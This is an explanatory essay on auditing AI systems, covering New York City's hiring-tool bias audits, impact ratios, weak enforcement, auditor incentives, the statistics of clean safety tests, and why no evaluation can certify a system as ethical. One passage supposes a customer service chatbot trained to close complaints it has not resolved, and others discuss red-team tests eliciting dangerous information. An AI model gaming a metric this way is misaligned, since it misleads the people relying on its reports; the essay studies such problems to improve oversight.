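Robinson objects in part to OpenAI's practice of releasing models and improving the safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's argument that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. One former employee's account doesn't show that any particular safety report was wrong, and OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only days before Robinson's essay appeared. But Robinson was in a position to know how much time staff had to follow up a worrying result, which readers can't tell from a system card.

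### What each level of access allows

An evaluator who can only send a program inputs and read its outputs can still show that it treats people differently. Suppose the evaluator gives a CV-sorting program 400 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. In 40 pairs only the man advances, and in 10 only the woman does. If names made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in far fewer than one in 1,000 such tests. The evaluator still doesn't know how real applicants fare, because men's and women's CVs also differ in other ways, such as career breaks.

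Records of real use would show what share of men and women advanced. If the employer also recorded how recruits performed, the auditor could estimate how often the program recommended someone unsuitable. Estimating how often it rejected someone suitable is much harder, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

An auditor who has the training data can check what the program learned to predict. For example, it may have learned which applicants past managers liked instead of which ones worked well.

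The model's internals are most informative when the model is simple, because the auditor can then see how many points it deducts for a career break. The individual numbers in a large neural network mean little by themselves, but an auditor can use them to calculate which small changes to a CV would alter the result most, and so find failures faster than by guessing.

None of this shows what the company knew or how recruiters use the scores. To find out, the auditor needs test logs, complaints, internal messages and interviews with staff, which might reveal, for example, that the company ran ten bias tests and published only the best result.

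Limited access matters most when an auditor finds nothing wrong. An auditor who can only query a system can still detect bias, but if the queries reveal no problems, many other possible faults remain unexamined. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York's rules largely leave it to auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their hiring software, so they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data.

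### What a New York bias audit computes

Since July 2023, New York's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to engage an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, including combinations such as Black women, but not age or disability.

The main figure is the impact ratio:

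impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just satisfies the 80 percent rule used in US employment. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking others.

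If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers may use the scores very differently. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, women's chance of an interview is one ninth of men's.

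Auditors may also pool data from several jobs and employers, which can hide differences in opposite directions:

| | Men who advance | Women who advance | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering job | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office job | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its worked example appears to pool all the data. A woman who wants to be an engineer would learn nothing useful from the pooled ratio in the table.

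### Why a missing report proves little

The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way. Two companies can therefore have different duties even if they use identical software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. No public body routinely checks these descriptions.

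*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what happened when 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each:

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none open | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The study warns that the 95 percent of employers without a published audit weren't necessarily breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool at all, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have put the report where the students couldn't find it, sent notices to applicants privately, or kept a finished audit secret. Some of these are lawful, but an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

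The number of employers the law covers is unknown. The 14 that published audits would be 70 percent of those covered if the law applied to 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in New York, but only about 10 percent if it applied to 134. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University students, so it may not represent shops or restaurants.

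Some employers probably do hide unfavourable results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Publishing a low impact ratio gives lawyers evidence for such a case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then didn't publish the audit.

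### What the published audits contain

In the audits in *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are more compatible than they seem because an audit can contain many ratios. If nine ratios in 386 are low and they occur independently, an audit with 30 ratios has roughly an even chance of containing one. An employer could therefore truthfully say that nearly all its ratios were good while one group was doing badly.

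Many of the ratios are also uncertain because applicants don't have to give their sex or ethnicity. Suppose the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants haven't given their sex. The published ratio would be 0.9. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 37.5 percent (45 of 120) and the ratio would fall to 0.75.

Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published audits, 83 percent of which lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. In the worst case for each group, which they accept is unlikely, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 percent.

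Some audits had more basic faults. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54 percent of audits contained one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the most selected one. About 16 percent of reports used test data instead of real applications, which the law allows when there are too few real ones. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit had no clear connection to how the tool treats people.

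Auditing companies have noticed some of the same weaknesses. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe problems with the data requirements, the groups covered and the metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Their company, Eticas.ai, built software for these audits, so it might gain from broader requirements. However, independent researchers make similar criticisms.

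### Enforcement up to 2026

The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they never learn about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department, Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same 32.

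*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that the department didn't consistently use the technical help available to it. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

By November 2026 it also had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools. The new commissioner's early priorities also include prices and subscriptions, which will compete with hiring audits for attention.

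The law may have affected employers even without enforcement. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reported that some employers were avoiding AI hiring tools, although by September 2024 only about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no action against anyone. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because no law requires employers to disclose the bias of the human recruiters who take over.

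Connecticut's rules, which take effect in October 2027, draw on New York's law but leave out the compulsory audit. The rules will require employers to tell applicants about a tool's purpose and data. Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

### When audits change what companies do

Public criticism can lead companies to improve their systems even when no law requires them to. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned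 women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't named, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group.

The contrast suggests that naming the companies made a difference, but it doesn't prove it, since nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time and they might have improved too. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. Even so, the researchers produced a result that the companies found hard to ignore just by querying their products. The researchers chose whom to test and published the failures side by side, whereas in New York each employer largely decides whether to appear at all.

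*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) reports on 12 months of observation at the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an ethics audit. The company had published its AI principles in November 2020 and commissioned an independent party to do the audit. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI.

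The main difficulties resembled those of running any large organisation. AstraZeneca had over 76,000 employees and let each business area develop its own rules for AI, so it was hard to apply the same standards everywhere. It was also hard to decide what the audit should cover, to communicate with staff and get them to change how they worked, and to measure the outcomes. Measuring outcomes is probably the most serious difficulty for an ethical evaluation. A company can easily count the projects its review board has examined, but the count doesn't show whether any patient was better off. AstraZeneca is only one company, though a smaller or less regulated one might well find the work harder.

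### Making auditors more trustworthy

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a poor system look respectable. Gerchick and colleagues found one New York audit that used only test data and had a dashboard marking every result green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and none of its published audits recorded a failure. An applicant who saw these labels could easily think that an auditor had shown the tool to be fair.

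This is a good argument against such labels, but a weaker one against compulsory audits, because researchers needed the published reports to find the random scores and missing data they criticised. The usual proposals for improvement concern who pays for audits, who may carry them out, what auditors can see and what they publish.

Payment matters because an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to please the client. Unusually strong evidence for this comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories chose and paid their auditors as usual. Others got an auditor chosen at random and paid from a central fund, and inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors in the second group reported more truthfully, and their factories cut their pollution.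 The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness, but a city could try the same arrangement for hiring software by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

Accreditation, which already exists for companies that issue ISO certificates, would help to exclude incompetent auditors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) considered how to raise standards. It counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, which covers audits and similar services, and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent providers made up a relatively small part of the market.

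The roadmap proposed work on a voluntary code of ethics, the skills that assurers need and their access to information. The government that published it, which has since left office, hoped that assurance would increase confidence in AI and speed up its adoption, and that the assurance market would reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption fell. A larger market wouldn't necessarily be stricter, since companies might simply buy more favourable reports.

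Protected access would give auditors a right to the data and records they need, and stop companies from suing them or cutting them off over an unwelcome finding. Companies also want protection. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered a safe harbour to employers that publish audits under a local law. A safe harbour would remove one reason for hiding bad results, but one that was too broad could also shield employers who kept using a tool they knew to be discriminatory. A time limit for correcting the problem might be a reasonable compromise.

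Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing audits in a standard format in a central public collection run by the enforcing agency. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits and found that some employers or auditors had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. A central collection would keep a record of tools whose results got worse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the companies that build the most advanced models, with outside auditors using confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It sets out four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels would require extensive access and many skilled people, but continuous checks could follow a model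 from one version to the next, for example from GPT-6 Astra to its shelved successor.

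## Why can no evaluation certify that a system is ethical?

Even an auditor with full access to a system, a guaranteed fee and legal protection from the company under audit probably couldn't certify the system as ethical. To do so, the auditor would need requirements that only a morally acceptable system could meet.

Some reasons are about ethics: people disagree about values, the same software can be used well or badly, and a system can work properly for a bad purpose. Others are about evidence: tests are finite, systems change, and companies tailor their systems to pass. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines despite the same problems with evidence, so those problems alone can't show that ethics is a special case.

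### Whose values would the certificate use?

An auditor has to know what the audit is supposed to establish. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, call this the "proof proposition" and say that a fairness audit needs a shared definition of fairness beforehand. But reasonable people choose different definitions, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, and fairness is only one of the values at stake.

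*The Specification Trap* (2025) gives the example of software for moderating online posts, which has to weigh four values: accuracy, respect for different cultures, the safety of users and their freedom to speak. Suppose a patient posts an unproven claim that a named local surgeon is dangerous. One moderator would leave the post up because other patients may need the warning, and another would remove it because a false accusation could ruin the surgeon. Both accept all four values, but the list doesn't rank them. A more detailed rule, such as one protecting "credible warnings", would leave them arguing about what is credible.

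Such cases are common. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites research on the data that people label to teach models which answers to prefer. In a substantial portion of that data, the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer. More facts may not help, because people can also disagree about which facts matter. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) draws on the philosophers Isaiah Berlin, Bernard Williams and John Rawls to argue that such conflicts should stay visible, but a certificate that just called the moderation system "ethical" would hide them.

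A certifier therefore has to take sides. That isn't necessarily wrong, since courts and parliaments do it all the time. But the certifier can't present its choice between the surgeon and the patients as a finding, as it could an error rate.

### The same software in two care homes

Suppose two care homes buy the same camera software, which sounds an alarm when a resident gets out of bed at night. In the first home, a nurse comes and helps the resident to the bathroom. In the second, one nurse looks after 60 people, and the managers deal with the constant alarms by locking the bedroom doors. The software is equally accurate in both homes, but the second home is using it wrongly. A certifier who examined only the software would have to give both homes the same result.

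This objection rules out certifying software by itself as ethical. It is weaker against certifying a particular use, because a certifier could visit the second home and find the locked doors. Regulators similarly approve a medicine for particular conditions. The remaining difficulty is mostly practical, since a product sold to 3,000 homes would need 3,000 visits, and a home that passed could lose its night nurse the following week.

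### A system that works well for a bad purpose

A product could work properly and still serve a bad purpose, like the gambling app that would do well on IEEE's four criteria. A company might also build software that predicts which employees are likely to join a union, so that managers can transfer them. Making that software more accurate or secure would only make it better at something the company shouldn't be doing.

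*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) distinguishes safety, which means avoiding certain harms, from legitimacy, which depends on proper authority and accountability to the people affected. For example, a program might allocate resources without discrimination even though the affected community had no say in its goal. Similarly, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a hiring program that recommends equal proportions of every group still has problems if applicants can't get a result corrected, or if disabled people had no chance to help develop it.

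A certifier could make a system's purpose one of the criteria. The EU does this when it bans social scoring, and an evaluator can check whether a system falls under the ban. But a purpose isn't legitimate merely because nobody has banned it. An evaluator can also find out who set the goal and whom they consulted, which is important but doesn't determine whether the goal is legitimate. A town could vote for software that harasses a minority, and an earthquake alarm would be worth having even if nobody had consulted the residents.

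### What 3,000 clean tests show

The 3/n limit used earlier for clean tests comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of uses, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

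When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than this, the testers would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* states that drug regulators rely on the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and that the rule also applies to subgroups.

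After 3,000 tests without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. If only 60 of the 3,000 tests involved people over 80, the failure rate for that group could be as high as 5 percent.

Multiplying the number of uses by the failure rate gives only a first approximation of total failures, because it assumes that failures are independent and conditions stay fixed (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026). The total also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compares three definitions, of which the narrowest covers only harmful answers and the broadest includes gibberish.

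A more serious problem is that the tests may not resemble real use. Razeghi shows that an audit can miss failures when the answers it examines differ from those the model produces after release. Even the same question can get different answers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that every model tested failed some of the time when fixed prompts were repeated. With the models' randomness setting at zero, about 5.5 percent of answers were failures. A single test of a prompt that fails this often would miss the problem about 19 times in 20.

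Researchers can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each question is to produce a bad answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability that each question would draw out dangerous information, even if it hadn't yet done so. They measured how this probability rose from the riskiest 1 percent of questions to the riskiest 0.1 percent, then extended the trend. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough for a warning, but an error that large could mean 1,000 failures a day instead of 100. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones.

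Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, disagrees with critics who conclude from such problems that safety tests are nearly worthless. If an unacceptable system would cause harm in 1 percent of uses, 299 trials without harm are enough to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 percent. Evidence is severely lacking only for rare harms, which include some of the worst.

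### Updates and incentives

Developers regularly retrain AI systems after release, which is why Ema and colleagues recommend auditing them during operation too. If an audit takes three months and the developer updates the system every two weeks, the developer will have released about six newer versions by the time the certificate arrives. An evaluation of the care home software could also become outdated if the home cut its staff, even with no change to the software.

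AI systems can change after certification. This is an objection to permanent certificates, but not to certificates that expire, as vehicle inspections do, and require a new evaluation when a system changes significantly. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) includes the timing of audits, triggers for revision and conditions for retiring a system among the arrangements needed after release. To decide whether a new evaluation is due, a company should compare each version with the one the auditor examined. If it compared each version only with the previous one, and a 2-point fall in accuracy triggered a new evaluation, five updates that each lowered accuracy by 1 point would reduce it by 5 points without triggering one.

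Companies that work to the test are harder to deal with. Once a certificate brings in customers, its holders have a reason to improve whatever it measures, even at the expense of what it is meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Mökander and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests.

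Companies can also distort a measure without cheating. If a certifier counts how many complaints a customer service chatbot closes within a day, the developer may train it to close complaints that it hasn't resolved. Checks on real use help, as road measurements did in exposing Volkswagen. Working to the test is also harmless if the test is close enough to the goal. A carmaker that cares only about its results in braking tests will still make cars that stop sooner. Few ethical qualities have a measure that good, so working to the test is more likely to distort an evaluation of ethics.

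### Other certificates for contested matters

It may seem odd to reject a certificate for ethical AI because people disagree about ethics, if other ethical approvals are worth having despite similar disagreement. Research-ethics committees approve experiments on people without general agreement on how much risk a child may face in a study that won't benefit the child, and fair-trade organizations certify coffee even though people disagree about what price is fair.

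A fair-trade label is useful because it makes a narrow claim, that producers and traders met a published standard. A shopper who thinks the standard's minimum price is too low can still learn something from it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar label for developers who train their models only on data from a public trust and let others verify this. *AI Certification* (2021) argues more generally that buyers can't easily find out for themselves whether a system protects privacy in many different settings, but an organised third party can collect the data. Both papers give good reasons to certify specific qualities, but neither supports the broad claims that existing certificates with "ethical" in their names imply.

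Research-ethics approval is a better counterexample, because the committee's members weigh the risks and benefits and reach an overall verdict. But they approve a single study with a specific plan and group of participants, and the researchers need permission for significant changes. Two committees can also reach different verdicts on the same plan. Approval gives researchers permission to proceed from a body entitled to grant it, but an approved study can still be unethical.

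### Can a fair procedure justify the decision?

If nobody can prove which values are right, a fair way of choosing between them may be enough, just as a candidate can legitimately win an election without being the best one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that philosophers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, instead of trying to identify the true principles. In a 2025 talk at the University of Oxford, Gabriel defended basing such principles on fair processes, because developers need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. Mökander and Floridi similarly want audits to help people reach "publicly defensible" resolutions, even if imperfect.

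The procedure should continue after release. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that anyone affected by a decision made with AI should be able to challenge it, get a prompt, impartial review, and receive an explanation and a remedy. The person may still disagree with the outcome. An evaluator can check much of this. For example, if reviewers have upheld the software's decision in all of the last 500 challenges, the evaluator should find out whether they ever seriously consider overruling it.

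A fair procedure can still lead to a bad result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that a transparent process cannot make a system's results legitimate if one group does badly over a long period. Gabriel's essay on justice also requires AI in certain public roles to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. People may disagree about the procedure too, including who should take part and whether anyone should have a veto.

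Amsterdam's handling of Smart Check shows the limits of what a procedure can establish. The city could have defended its decision to run the pilot by citing its tests, consultations and changes to the model. A better procedure would have involved the elected councillors earlier and given the city more authority to decide, but it still wouldn't have shown that the benefit recipients who opposed the project were wrong.

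### Finding a breach

It is often easier to show that a system is unacceptable than that it is acceptable. A system is ethically sound only if nothing about it is seriously wrong, so one serious wrong can be enough to reject it. If a welfare program leads officials to accuse people of fraud without giving them a chance to reply, an evaluator can condemn this without deciding which fairness measure is best. People with very different values can agree on minimum standards such as a chance to reply.

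The size of this advantage depends on the claim. If a hospital claims that its chatbot never reveals another patient's records, one confirmed case refutes the claim, and no number of clean tests proves it. Claims about rates are different. Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, after a test with 520 prompts. Converted into odds, the results are:

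| Rates compared | No failures in 520 tests | One failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1 | Favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favours the lower rate by about 1.3 to 1 | Favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1 |

In the first row, even a result with one failure suggests that the failure rate is below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent rate would be expected to fail about five times. In the second row, a clean result is weak evidence of a low rate, and a single failure is slightly stronger evidence of a high one. But in both cases, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the system can cause the harm.

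The value of finding no breach also depends on how hard the evaluators looked. When a study reports that a treatment had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, in how many patients and for how long. The same questions are sensible for an audit that reports no breaches.

Shared minimums have their own weaknesses. Everyone may agree that people accused of fraud deserve a hearing, but disagree about whether a ten-minute phone call counts as one. Mökander and colleagues also warn that tools covering only minimum requirements give organisations little incentive to do better.

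### What people become able to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges policies by what people are able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first is free to eat. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) proposes using this approach in audits. The auditor identifies what a system is supposed to enable people to do, then asks what else they need to benefit from it. For example, a bicycle makes people much freer in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not in a desert.

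Ratti and Graves imagine software that chooses which diabetes patients get delivered meals. Its designers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave. If the program sends frozen meals to 1,000 patients and 150 of them can't store or heat the food, counting deliveries would not reveal the problem, but an audit of capabilities should. A patient who could use the meals but prefers to cook would still count as having the capability. The auditor would also investigate gaps in the data, since a patient with no recent test results may have had no transport to the clinic.

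This approach handles the problem of the two care homes well, because the auditor has to examine the place as well as the software. It also makes the purpose of a system part of the audit. But it doesn't remove disagreements about values. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities that a government should secure for everyone up to some threshold, and Ratti and Graves acknowledge that it isn't clear where the threshold lies. Somebody also has to decide which capabilities matter, since some, such as being able to become a hitman, aren't worth protecting. Ratti and Graves consider only health to keep their example simple. An auditor who included Nussbaum's other central capabilities would have more to measure and would face more disagreements.

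### A statement that evidence could support

An evaluator can make a more limited claim, which readers can check and dispute. Suppose a city's clinics use a program to choose diabetes patients for free meals and to draft the invitations. The evaluator might publish this statement, in which all the details are invented:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.3, with a cut-off score of 0.6 and no learning from new data |
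| Use | Suggesting patients for free meals and drafting letters to them. A nurse makes each decision. The evaluation doesn't cover using the scores to refuse other care. |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes who have electronic records at the city's 12 public clinics |
| Criteria | The clinics and a panel of nine patients chose these in advance: the program finds at least 80 percent of patients in need in every language group; no letter reveals another patient's details; at least 90 percent of selected patients can store and heat the meals; and staff answer at least 90 percent of requests for a second look within ten working days. |
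| Evidence | The program found 430 of 500 patients in need (86 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 83 to 89). In the smallest language group it found 34 of 40 (85 percent, with an interval of 74 to 96), which is too few patients to show that it meets the criterion. None of 3,000 test letters revealed another patient's details, so the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent. In a pilot, 184 of 200 selected patients could store and heat the meals, and staff answered 38 of 40 requests in time. |
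| Open disagreements | Two panel members want the city to give patients money instead of meals. One doctor objects to the program's use of missed appointments as data. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, the cut-off or the use, or if a quarterly check finds that the program misses more than 20 percent of patients in need in any language group. The clinics stop sending letters immediately if one reveals another patient's details. |

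Someone who wants the city to hand out money can accept every figure in this statement and still oppose the program. A neighbouring city with more homeless patients can see that it should repeat the check on freezers and microwaves before buying the software. The clinics can also use the evidence in the kind of structured case that Porter and colleagues propose, to argue that the program is acceptable overall. Such a case gives "defeasible reasons" for its conclusion, meaning reasons that new evidence could overturn. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators still lack settled ways to measure some of the things such a case would have to cover, including restrictions on people's autonomy.

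Fewer people will read a statement this long than a mark with the word "ethical" on it. The clinics could print a short version on the invitations, giving the program's purpose, the expiry date and how to ask for a second look. They should also tell patients in the smallest language group that nobody has yet shown that the program works well enough for them.
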